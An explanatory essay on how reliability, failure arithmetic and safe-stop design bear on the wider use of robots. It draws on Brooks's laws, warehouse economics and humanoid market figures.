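# Reliability and Safe Shutdown as Conditions for the Wider Use of Robots

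## What it means for a robot to be reliable and to fail safely

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and physically acts on them with some independence from a human operator. For decades most robots worked in factories, often behind fences, repeating one motion on parts that arrived in the same place every time. Companies now also use them in warehouses, hospitals, streets and homes, where a box may be torn, a floor may be wet or a child may be in the way. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of roughly human-shaped robots and found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology.

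How far people can trust a robot depends on how often it fails and on what happens when it does. Improving one can make the other worse. For example, a warehouse robot might halt every ten minutes because it cannot make sense of a box, then wait for a worker to help. It hurts nobody, but it stops too often for anyone to pay for it. The manufacturer then adjusts the software so that the robot halts about once a month. The robot now gets far more done, but it may also be more dangerous, because some of the halts that the manufacturer removed occurred when a person's hand was between two boxes.

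Engineers distinguish reliability, availability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a robot does its task without failure for a stated time or number of attempts, under stated conditions. Availability is the share of scheduled time in which it can work. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes reliability as continuity of correct service and availability as readiness for it. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, as defined in the machinery standard ISO 12100, on which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) builds. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface or a heavy load. A hazardous situation, which may lead to harm, arises when a person comes within reach of the hazard.

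Safety depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software and safety for about forty years, used a gun as an example in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. If someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, the gun is both reliable and safe. In a crowded shopping mall, the same gun is just as reliable but is not safe.

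### Measuring reliability and availability

For a machine that people repair and put back to work, the usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average time it runs before it next fails. Its companion is the mean time to repair (MTTR). QNX's *Terminology*, a software company's glossary, combines the two into availability, which works out as:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

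A robot that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair has an availability of 100/102, or about 98%. One that runs for only 10 hours between failures and takes just as long to repair has an availability of 10/12, or about 83%. Over a forty-hour week, repairs would take up about three-quarters of an hour for the first robot and most of a working day for the second.

Castanier warns in *Reliability Engineering* that people often confuse repair time with total downtime. If a repair takes 2 hours but the technician takes a day to arrive, the robot is down for 26 hours. A robot that runs an average of 100 hours between failures would then be available 79% of the time, rather than 98%.

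A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours can fail well before it has run for 100 hours. *Reliability Terms* defines the failure rate as the inverse of the MTBF, so this robot's rate is one failure per 100 hours. If that rate stays constant, the probability of running for a time t without failure is e^(−t/MTBF). The robot then has a 92% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without failure, while a robot with an MTBF of 10 hours has a 45% chance. Each has a 37% chance of running for as long as its own MTBF without failure. Real machines wear, so their failure rates do not stay constant, but the formula gives a reasonable first estimate for the middle of a machine's life.

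A reliability figure also depends on which machine it describes. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that in 2019 makers of industrial arms claimed mean times between failures (MTBFs) of 40,000 to 100,000 hours. The upper figure is more than eleven years of continuous running. Sickler, who worked for the automation company Tend.ai, nonetheless thought that whole work cells might be less reliable than their users wanted. Both claims can be true, because a cell also contains grippers, cameras, cables and feeders, and if any one of them can stop the work, their failure rates add to the arm's.

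Availability can also make a robot seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a worker needs only twenty seconds to restart the warehouse robot that halts every ten minutes. Its availability is about 97%, nearly as high as that of the robot that breaks down every 100 hours, but the worker has to restart it about 46 times in an eight-hour shift.

Many roboticists count interventions, the occasions on which a person must help, correct or restart a robot. *Habilis-β* (2026) evaluates a neural network for controlling robots by having the robot repeat a task, typically for an hour. It counts an intervention whenever a cycle overruns its time limit or the operator stops the robot and it needs outside help to recover. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports the mean time and mean distance between interventions during woodland surveys. In most of these interventions,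 the operator drove the robot by hand for less than 20 seconds or less than 5 metres. The interventions were clustered in certain parts of certain missions, so the averages described neither the easy ground nor the hard ground very well.

### How small errors add up

Useful jobs have many steps. To clear a table, a robot must find each plate, grasp it, lift it, carry it and put it down, and one dropped plate spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all N steps succeed with probability p^N. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will therefore finish a fifty-step job about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). At 98% per step, it will finish 36% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents that starts from the same arithmetic, gives 69 steps as the length at which a job with 99% success per step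 becomes more likely to fail than succeed. To finish a fifty-step job 95% of the time, a robot needs to succeed at each step about 99.9% of the time, which means cutting its error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%.

A robot can also become more reliable by noticing its mistakes and trying again. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives a simple model of this. The robot succeeds at a step on the first try with probability p. If it fails, it detects the failure with probability d and then repairs it with probability r, so its chance of getting past the step is p + (1 − p) × d × r. With p at 98%, d at 90% and r at 80%, each step effectively succeeds 99.4% of the time and the fifty-step job about 76% of the time. A robot that recovers from its mistakes can therefore finish the job more often than a more precise robot that does not. The model leaves out the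 time that recovery takes and assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting damage, which may not hold for fragile objects such as wine glasses.

All of this multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of the others. In robots, the steps are often not independent, and the calculated result can then be too high or too low.

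Suppose that in a fleet of 100 robots, 99 never fail and one, with a bent gripper, fails at every step. The average step succeeds 99% of the time, and 99 robots finish a fifty-step job. If every robot instead had an independent 99% chance of success at each step, only about 60 would finish. Real fleets are less extreme, but *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots and 9,834 attempts, found two robots that succeeded in most of their attempts and two that failed in most of theirs. Failures also cluster in software. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.5 on chains of twenty subtasks, each of which it could do alone about 95% of the time. If success on each subtask were independent, it would be expected to complete 35% of the chains, but it completed 73%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate step, and part appears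 to be real, since a model that succeeds at the start of a chain tends to succeed at the rest.

An early step can succeed and still spoil a later one. For example, a robot may successfully grasp a mug by the rim but then be unable to fit it under the tap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a dissertation, describes this as a common way for chains of individually reliable behaviours to fail. Small errors can also accumulate. *AnyUser* (2026), which describes a system for directing household robots with sketches, audited failures on long tasks and found that 17% occurred in the first third of the route, 25% in the middle third and 58% in the last. If every step had the same chance of failing, more failures would have occurred early, because a run that has already failed cannot fail again. The likely cause was small position errors that grew along the route.

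Wrongly assuming that failures are independent does the most damage when an engineer relies on backups. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand hours, and their failures are independent, they will rarely fail together. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a Lockheed L-1011 airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the sealing rings off newly installed oil plugs on every engine. Having three engines protects an aircraft against independent failures, but here the same maintenance mistake affected all three.

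### Faults, foreseen hazards and surprises

A missing seal is a component fault, meaning that a part is broken, worn or wrongly fitted. Avižienis and colleagues explain that such a fault produces an error, which is a wrong value or condition inside the system, and that the error becomes a failure only if it reaches the service the system delivers. For example, a cracked position sensor (fault) gives a wrong joint angle (error), and the arm misses the box (failure). Engineers have good tools for dealing with component faults, since they can list the parts, estimate how often each one breaks, and add checks or spares.

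A foreseen hazard can arise without any broken part, as when a worker reaches into the path of a properly working arm or low sun dazzles a camera that meets its specification. ISO 21448, a separate standard for road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers dangers of this sort, in which the system has no faults but its design or performance is not good enough for the conditions. Adding an identical spare does little here, since a second camera of the same model would be dazzled too. But because the designers know about the sun, they can fit a different type of sensor, restrict the hours of work or slow the robot down, and then test whether the remedy works.

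The hardest problems are situations that nobody foresaw. According to the accepted account, which Dulac and colleagues retell, such a situation caused NASA's Mars Polar Lander to crash. As the spacecraft descended, it unfolded its legs, and the movement produced a brief spurious signal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs worked and the software did what its programmers intended, but the designers had missed the interaction between the two.

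Manufacturers can lengthen the list of foreseen hazards, but they cannot complete it. ISO 21448 calls for them to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the American road-safety regulator, treats "known-unsafe" and "unknown-unsafe" scenarios as separate targets for testing. The search is worthwhile because designers can deal with each new hazard that testers find. But there are too many combinations of conditions to check them all. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent already make more than a million combinations, and Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM cites an estimate of 10^40 possible states for a single aircraft collision-avoidance system. Even with unlimited time, testers could list only conditions that occurred to someone.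 Leveson makes the same objection to simulation, which can show only that a system handles what its designers thought of. For robots that learn from data, the difficulty takes the form of out-of-distribution situations, which are unlike anything in the training data.

Dulac and colleagues point to a way around the problem. Shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Similarly, a response that works whatever the cause covers the cases missing from the list, provided that such a response exists and is triggered in time.

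### Safe states

Many machines have a safe state, a condition in which the machine poses no unacceptable risk and can remain until help comes. A machine is fail-safe if its builders designed it so that a fault leads to such a state. It is fail-operational if its essential functions continue after a fault.

A lift is the classic fail-safe machine. Springs press its brake closed and an electric current holds it open, so the brake grips when the power fails, even if the designers did not foresee the cause. The passengers are stuck, but they can wait for the engineer.

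A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually fail safely by shutting off. If its joints have spring-loaded brakes that engage when power is lost, cutting the power leaves it standing still, and a motionless arm is harmless to almost everyone. An arm without brakes may sag or drop what it holds. Even with brakes, an arm that has pinned someone's hand to a table will keep it pinned. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on where the arm was and who was near it. Standards distinguish several ways of stopping a machine and grade how rarely the stopping function itself may fail.

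An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, because shutting everything down at 10,000 metres would cause an accident. Designers therefore make a large airliner fail-operational, meaning that it has at least two engines and, if one fails, the rest must be able to carry it to a runway, where it can stop. This adds weight, expense and maintenance, and it works only to the extent that the duplicate parts fail independently, which the L-1011's engines did not. Degraded modes, described by Avižienis and colleagues, are an intermediate arrangement in which a partly failed system still offers a reduced service, as when a robot with a failing camera continues at walking pace.

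Cutting the power does not make every robot safe. A walking robot must continually power its joints to keep its balance. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that the traditional remedy of cutting power is therefore a hazard, because it makes the robot fall. Unexpected situations pose a further problem for robots of any shape. The lift's brake engages automatically when the current is lost. A robot whose parts all work may have nothing to trigger a stop when it meets a scene its designers never imagined, and may carry on with no sign of uncertainty.

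Roboticists disagree about how much reliability and safe failure matter to the spread of robots. Many hold that robots will spread only as far as people can rely on them to work unaided and to fail harmlessly. Others think that the range of things a robot can do, its price, or the supply of people ready to help it matters more. Roboticists also disagree about whether a robot that meets something unexpected should cut its power at once, reach a stable position first, or keep working in a reduced way.

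## The view that reliability decides how far robots spread

A robot that works well in a demonstration may be of little use to a customer. Ajay Kulkarni, who runs the data company Tiger Data, argues in Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* that a robot with an 80% success rate makes a great video. But a warehouse needs a robot that keeps working through millions of cycles, including odd cases and unsupervised night shifts. Engineers count success rates in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

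Kulkarni's clearest example comes from surgery. Researchers from Johns Hopkins and Stanford used about 20 hours of video to train a model that could make a da Vinci surgical robot handle a needle and stitch tissue by itself. Surgeons still control every movement of the da Vinci robots that treat patients. Kulkarni infers that reliability is the obstacle, since the robots already have the ability. This inference goes a little too far, because stitching is only one part of an operation and a robot that can stitch may be unable to do the rest.

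### Brooks's three laws of robotics

Rodney Brooks has made a fuller case. He directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, founded the robot makers iRobot, known for the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics. In 2024 he published three laws, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, which come to this:

1. A robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do, and people will not accept the robot unless it keeps that promise.
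2. Robots that share a space with people must not take away those people's agency, especially when the robots fail.
3. A technique needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each further nine takes another ten years.

Brooks sets a standard as high as 99.9% because customers must be able to take success for granted, though he does not derive the exact figure. In a laboratory, graduate students help the robot through its demonstration. A customer has no such help, and expects the robot to succeed on the 8,354th attempt as it did on the earlier ones. If a household robot did twenty tasks a day, it would fail about once a day at 95% success, once every five days at 99% and once every seven weeks at 99.9%. Someone whose robot fails every day has to check its work, which takes away much of the point of owning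 it.

What counts as a failure depends partly on the robot's appearance. People don't expect a Roomba to climb stairs, because it is a flat disc. Owners are likely to expect a robot shaped like a person to do whatever a person can, so the manufacturer has to make many more tasks reliable before owners are satisfied.

Brooks also thinks that a safe stop is not enough. Most robots need an emergency stop button, but he holds that the people who built and sold the robot have failed if a customer ever feels the need to press it. He does not object to the button, which may prevent an injury, but a customer who reaches for it has already seen the robot do something they could not trust.

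His point about agency concerns the people around a failing robot. Hospital robots that carry dirty sheets are supposed to save nurses work, but one that does not move aside in an emergency can block a trolley carrying a critically ill patient. In San Francisco, driverless cars entered fire scenes, could not navigate them and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. Firefighters could have told a human driver to move, but they had no way of moving these cars or communicating with them. Even when stationary, the cars were unsafe because they obstructed people trying to save lives.

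One remedy is to let bystanders take over. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, on his blog, that anyone in a warehouse can grab one of the mobile robots made by his current company, Robust AI, and push it somewhere else. This makes each failure less of a nuisance, though it doesn't make the robots fail less often. It would be harder with a car.

### How long each nine takes

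The rule of ten years per nine has weaker support than the rest. Brooks bases it on his experience, saying that he has rarely seen a technique reach a deployed robot less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. His fifty years in the field and his record as a forecaster give this remark some weight. He scored his own 2018 predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and judged that they had held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But his remark covers only the first ten years. For the later nines, he says just that finding and removing the remaining problems takes many more years.

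In *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks describes a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix, which is a plausible reason to expect slow progress. Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, made a similar point in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), telling the podcaster Dwarkesh that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work.

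As a robot becomes more reliable, its engineers have fewer failures to learn from. Seeing 100 failures takes 10,000 attempts at 99% success but 100,000 at 99.9%. If engineers must study about the same number of failures to gain each additional nine, each nine takes ten times as much experience as the last. A fleet whose total experience grew by 26% a year would have ten times as much after a decade and gain one nine, which matches Brooks's rule. If experience grew tenfold in three years, and engineers could fix problems as fast as they found them, the next nine might take only three years. The rule may therefore reflect how fast robot fleets used to grow rather than a fixed property of robots.

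To test the rule, researchers could pick a set of robot techniques and date the first solid laboratory demonstration of each. They would then record when robots using each technique first reached 99.9% success in commercial use, then 99.99%, and so on. They would have to pick the techniques before looking at the results, and include some that never left the laboratory.

The starting date would matter a great deal. In another post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, but says people began to think of such cars as practical only after a competition in 2007. His rule allows five nines by 2017 if the count starts in 1987, but only three if it starts in 2007, which means a failure rate a hundred times higher. The researchers would also have to decide whether a car's task is to drive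 a mile or to complete a trip.

The rule sets a minimum of ten years, so only faster progress could refute it. The best candidates are learned policies, which are neural networks trained on data to turn what a robot senses into actions. If a laboratory first demonstrated such a policy in 2023, and robots using it completed 99.9% of their tasks for customers without help before 2033, Brooks would be wrong about that technique.

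### What failures cost

The economic argument starts with the time people spend rescuing robots that fail. Suppose a robot attempts 60 tasks in each hour it runs, and every failure stops it until a person has spent 5 minutes fixing the problem. At a 95% success rate, it fails three times an hour and takes up 15 minutes of someone's time, so one person can keep at most 4 such robots running. At 99%, the limit is 20 robots, and at 99.9%, it is 200.

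These are upper limits, because failures are not evenly spaced. If two robots stop together, one has to wait, and a helper who is already busy for the whole hour can never catch up. An event that affects every robot at once is worse. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to cross. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo said that the spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. A company therefore has to employ enough helpers for its worst hours or accept that its robots will stand still during them. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make a profit.

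A robot that is standing still also costs money. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, a two-legged humanoid that moves containers in warehouses and factories, gave its prices in an S-4, a registration document filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned merger. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that the forthcoming model rents for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Without the deployment fee, an hour of work costs about $53 if the robot works 160 hours a month and $26 if it works 330. Spread over three years, the fee would add about $2 an hour at 330 hours a month.

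A customer will compare this with the cost of a worker. Sankar (2026) estimates in *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the filing, that an American warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including payroll taxes and benefits or an agency's markup. Digit would cost the same per hour if it worked roughly 330 hours a month, or about two shifts. This assumes the robot does as much in an hour as the worker; at half the speed, the same work would cost twice as much.

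The table combines the two calculations to show how much reliability is worth. It assumes that the customer schedules the robot for 330 hours a month, that the robot fails as in the example above, and that help costs $26 an hour and always arrives at once. The failure rates are invented, not Digit's.

| Success per task | Rental per hour of work, including stoppages | Cost of help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
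| 95% | $32.20 | $6.50 | $38.70 |
| 99% | $27.05 | $1.30 | $28.35 |
| 99.9% | $25.89 | $0.13 | $26.02 |

Raising reliability from 95% to 99% saves about $10 an hour, which largely determines whether the robot can compete with a worker. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves only a little over $2 an hour. Helpers' wages and lost rental time therefore don't explain why a customer would insist on 99.9%, at least when each failure takes five minutes to fix.

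Damage could explain why very high reliability matters. If each failure also spoiled $20 worth of goods, the losses would be $60 an hour at 95% reliability, $12 at 99% and $1.20 at 99.9%. The wish to leave robots unattended could also explain it. Two robots working an eight-hour night would fail about ten times in total at 99%, so someone would have to stay in the building. At 99.9% they would fail about once, and the owner might be willing to leave the stopped robot until morning. The case for very high reliability is strongest where failures are expensive or no helper is nearby, and weaker in a large, well-staffed warehouse.

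Some arguments based on the cost of an hour's work involve more than reliability. Daniel Diez, chief business officer of Agility Robotics, says that "Digit's uptime is the business case", and the company expects its next model to work more than 20 hours a day. If it did so every day, the rental would fall to about $14 an hour. But the company attributes the longer hours to a battery that runs for 90 minutes and charges in 9, and faster charging does not reduce the number of failures. The hourly cost also depends on demand. Sankar points out that a robot that can work 20 hours a day may be placed in a building that runs one shift in February, and the customer pays the same monthly fee.

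### How safety could open new workplaces

Safety may also determine where a robot can work. Every Digit robot that Agility has deployed with customers so far works inside a work cell, an area with physical barriers that keep people out. A work cell suits a robot that moves containers between fixed points, but not one that works in a kitchen or in an aisle where people are picking goods.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes robots spreading in a series of steps. The company's next model, Digit 5, should achieve what it calls cooperative safety, which means working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. That would let Digit into more parts of factories and warehouses. Experience there would help the company improve its safety technology and collect the evidence it needs for the next step, and so on through shops and hospitals to homes. According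 to Agility, each of these markets is "dramatically larger" than the one before. If that is right, a maker that neglects safety may sell plenty of robots at first but later be shut out of most of the market.

*Humanoid robots*, an article by the consultancy McKinsey, also puts safety first, arguing that robots cannot leave controlled areas without it. It then lists how long a robot can keep working, its dexterity and its price, and says that humanoids will not spread widely until makers have dealt with all four. McKinsey thinks, for instance, that the cost of a humanoid must fall from $150,000–$500,000 to $20,000–$50,000. This is a weaker claim than the view that reliability decides how far robots spread, since safety may be the first obstacle without being the largest.

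There is still little commercial evidence for Agility's argument. The company reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, which suggests that at least one customer wants what Agility promises for the new model. Sankar found that these orders come from a single contract for 1,000 robots, that they depend on contractual milestones and product features, and that the buyer also receives rights to Agility shares as it deploys the robots. Agility's sales in 2025 were $1.8 million. The company expects the first customers to receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027. If safety is the main obstacle to wider use of humanoids, orders from other customers should rise soon after the robots start working outside their cells. If the robots prove safe but sales stay low, the obstacle is more likely to be price or ability.

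Most of the people who make these arguments have something to sell. Agility sells robots and is trying to raise more than $600 million through its merger, and McKinsey sells advice. A vice president of Nvidia, which supplies the computer for Digit 5's safety system, says in Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* that safe operation around people is what takes humanoids from pilots to large deployments. Kulkarni, who wants robot makers to invest in handling operational data, runs a data company. Brooks sells robots that, he says, need no remote operators.

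None of this makes the arguments wrong, and some makers have made admissions that do not help their sales, which deserve more weight than a press release. According to Digital Trends' *Before you buy into robot butlers hear what humanoid builders admit*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, industry executives and engineers concede that humanoids are still too unreliable for messy housework with many steps. Brooks is even more pessimistic, predicting that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to work close to people until after 2036 unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. He and Agility agree that safety is important but disagree about whether a two-legged robot can soon provide it.

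### Trust and liability

Robots need to avoid injuring people much more reliably than they avoid dropping boxes. Suppose one task in a million injures someone, and each injury costs $1 million in compensation, legal fees and lost work. At 60 tasks an hour, the expected cost is $60 an hour, more than twice the rental. To reduce that to 60 cents an hour, the maker would have to cut injuries to one in 100 million tasks. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time would fail 100,000 times in that many tasks, so all but one of those failures would have to be harmless. People who hold this view therefore want robots to fail safely when they do fail, in addition to failing rarely.

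The number of accidents also grows with the number of robots. A robot that runs 330 hours a month at this pace does about 240,000 tasks a year. With one injury per 100 million tasks, 1,000 robots would injure two or three people a year. In its filing, Agility envisages 25,000 robots by 2035, which would injure about 60 people a year. Each robot would be as safe as before, but the public would hear about accidents every week rather than a few times a year.

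Many in the industry fear that one widely reported accident could close a market to everyone. The history of robotaxis gives this fear some support, although the accident in that case helped to end one company without closing the market. In 2023 a car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a person for tens of feet after a human-driven car had hit them. General Motors suspended the service later that year and disbanded it in December 2024. But Brooks adds that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems, so the way it handled the accident may have done as much harm as the accident itself. Waymo kept running its service and by 2025 was operating in five major American cities, although it took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

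Humanoid makers may be more exposed when a rival's robot hurts someone, because few of them have a long safety record to point to. Each maker pays for the injuries its own robots cause, but all of them share the damage to the industry's reputation, so a careless company bears only part of the harm it causes. Damion Shelton (2026), Agility's co-founder, told a US Senate subcommittee that the industry owes the public a solid safety argument backed by data, and that makers should gain experience in controlled settings first. Common safety standards would make it harder for one company to put the others at risk. They might also protect Agility from cheaper competitors, such as the Chinese humanoid that Shelton told the senators was on sale in the United States for less than $20,000.

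## The view that ability, cost or human help matters more

A robot can be reliable and still be of little use to most buyers. In one trial, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. A commercial laundry might want one, but a family would also need it to fold jeans, fitted sheets and jumpers. Some roboticists therefore think that the range of tasks a robot can do matters more than how rarely it fails. Others think price matters more, or argue that failures matter little if someone can fix them quickly.

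### What robots can do so far

The napkin trial appears in a 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Its researchers chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, based on their economic importance, how useful the skills would be elsewhere, and whether there was enough evidence to judge. For each task, they assessed the best robot's success rate, speed, cost and ability to cope with new places and objects. They left out robots that follow a script or that a person controls. They gave each task one of five grades.

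| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Robots have shown most of the skills, with reasonable reliability | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
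| Pilot | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

Robots do best where their surroundings are controlled or small errors do not matter. Being 10 centimetres off course rarely matters when a robot crosses a room, but it will make the robot miss a glass it is reaching for. Warehouses suit robots because the owner can arrange the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that works in an area without people and picks items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told Epoch in interviews that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

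Epoch concludes that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot doing the task its engineers trained it for, in the setting where they trained it. The American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. Epoch takes this as a sign that the engineers had trained it on that lock. Speed is less of an obstacle because robots, though typically three to ten times slower than people, can work for longer, or while their owner is out.

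For homes, Epoch argues that the range of tasks a robot can do and its robustness matter more than its reliability at each task. It expects a robot that can fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability to find a large market even at around $20,000. This conflicts with Brooks's standard of 99.9%, which allows only a hundredth as many failures as 90% does.

A robot does not need a wide range of abilities to sell. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers each do one job, and Epoch puts their combined market at $10 billion. Narrow ability limits which jobs robots can do, but it has not stopped them from spreading within those jobs.

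### Unreliable, or not general enough?

If a robot loads a dishwasher perfectly in the laboratory but drops plates in a customer's kitchen, the customer will call it unreliable, while its engineers may say it does not generalise. Both are right because they are judging the robot under different conditions.

The startup Ultra Robotics tested a box-sorting robot for a couple of weeks and everything went perfectly, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. At the customer's site, the robot's suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first package. Labels take time to stick firmly, and those on the laboratory boxes had been on for two to four weeks. Another startup, Fauna Robotics, trained a robot to get up off the floor, which mostly worked until the robot had to do it on a rough, high-friction carpet in one office.

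To tell the two problems apart, testers could measure failure rates separately on familiar and unfamiliar cases. If a share u of the cases is unfamiliar, and the robot fails at rate F on familiar cases and U on unfamiliar ones, then:

overall failure rate = (1 − u) × F + u × U

Suppose robot A fails on 2% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while robot B fails on 4.8% of both. If a tenth of the cases are unfamiliar, both robots fail 4.8% of the time and a customer could not tell them apart. A's failure rate falls to 2.3% in a factory where only 1% of cases are unfamiliar and rises to 16% in a home where half are, while B's stays at 4.8%. A's engineers should broaden its training or keep it in familiar places, but B's engineers need to find out why it fails on familiar cases.

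The testers would have to decide what counts as familiar before the trial, for instance by keeping some rooms and objects out of the training data. They would also have to allow for how hard each task is. Physical Intelligence reports that its robots fold T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time but harder items such as jeans only 75%, and that gap may have nothing to do with how familiar jeans are. To separate the two effects, the testers could train a second copy of the robot on the unfamiliar cases. Unfamiliarity was the problem if the second copy does much better, but not if both copies fail equally often.

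Physical Intelligence made this kind of comparison for tidying. It trained a model on data from about 104 homes and tested it in others, where it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. But Epoch notes that the robot often failed on its first try. For this task, new rooms seem to add little to the failure rate, and most failures seem to come from ordinary unreliability. Epoch suspects that unfamiliar states of an object, such as a dishwasher that is already nearly full, are harder to handle than new rooms, and it found no tests of them in kitchen cleaning.

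When a robot's skills transfer poorly to new places, a company can sometimes pay to train it for each one. AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoids, took about four months to get its first factory workstation running but only one to two weeks for each copy, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). A manufacturer with fifty identical workstations can spread the cost of those four months, but a family can't, and does not want to retrain its robot whenever it buys new pans. Poor transfer is therefore largely a matter of cost in factories, but a separate obstacle in homes and on building sites.

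### Robots that sell on price

Even a fully reliable robot will not sell if something cheaper does the same job. At the rental price Agility has announced, a Digit that worked 330 hours a month and never failed would still cost about $26 an hour. If a conveyor did the work for $15 an hour, no improvement in Digit's reliability would close the gap. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* reports that companies can often install a single-purpose arm faster and with more predictable results than a humanoid. In the same article, Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that a versatile robot justifies its extra cost only if it does several jobs. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) points out that many factories already own arms that repeat one motion. Companies do not always prefer fixed machines, however.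 Epoch describes how Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots.

Robots with a reputation for unreliability can also sell well. The research firm SemiAnalysis writes that humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree have had a reputation for imperfect reliability and for being useful only in research and entertainment. But they are cheap, and their average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Wessling (2026) reports in *What does Unitree Robotics' IPO mean for the humanoid industry?* that Unitree's yearly sales rose from 5 humanoids to 5,215 over the same period. The company made a profit of about $41 million in 2025. Price was not the only cause of the growth in sales, since Unitree launched its first humanoid only in August 2023 and its robots later danced on Chinese television's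 most prominent variety show.

About 70% of those robots went to universities and research institutions. Most of Unitree's other customers buy humanoids "for show", to attract people to shops, tourist sites and exhibitions, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026). Both groups can put up with failures, since a laboratory has engineers on hand and may want to study why the robot fell, and a fall during a dance spoils only one performance.

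The wider market looks similar. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Over 60% were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and about 19% were for service work such as guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, roughly 4,000 robots in total. Companies shipped another 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's figures, attributes most of the growth to parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot alone expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by year's end. Counterpoint still regards factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

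These numbers are uncertain. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoids in the first half of the year, close to Counterpoint's total. But it classed more than 70% of them as industrial or commercial, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), while Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and warehousing add up to only 37%. Smart Analytics Global may count robots hired out for performances as commercial, in which case the difference comes mostly from how the two firms classify the robots.

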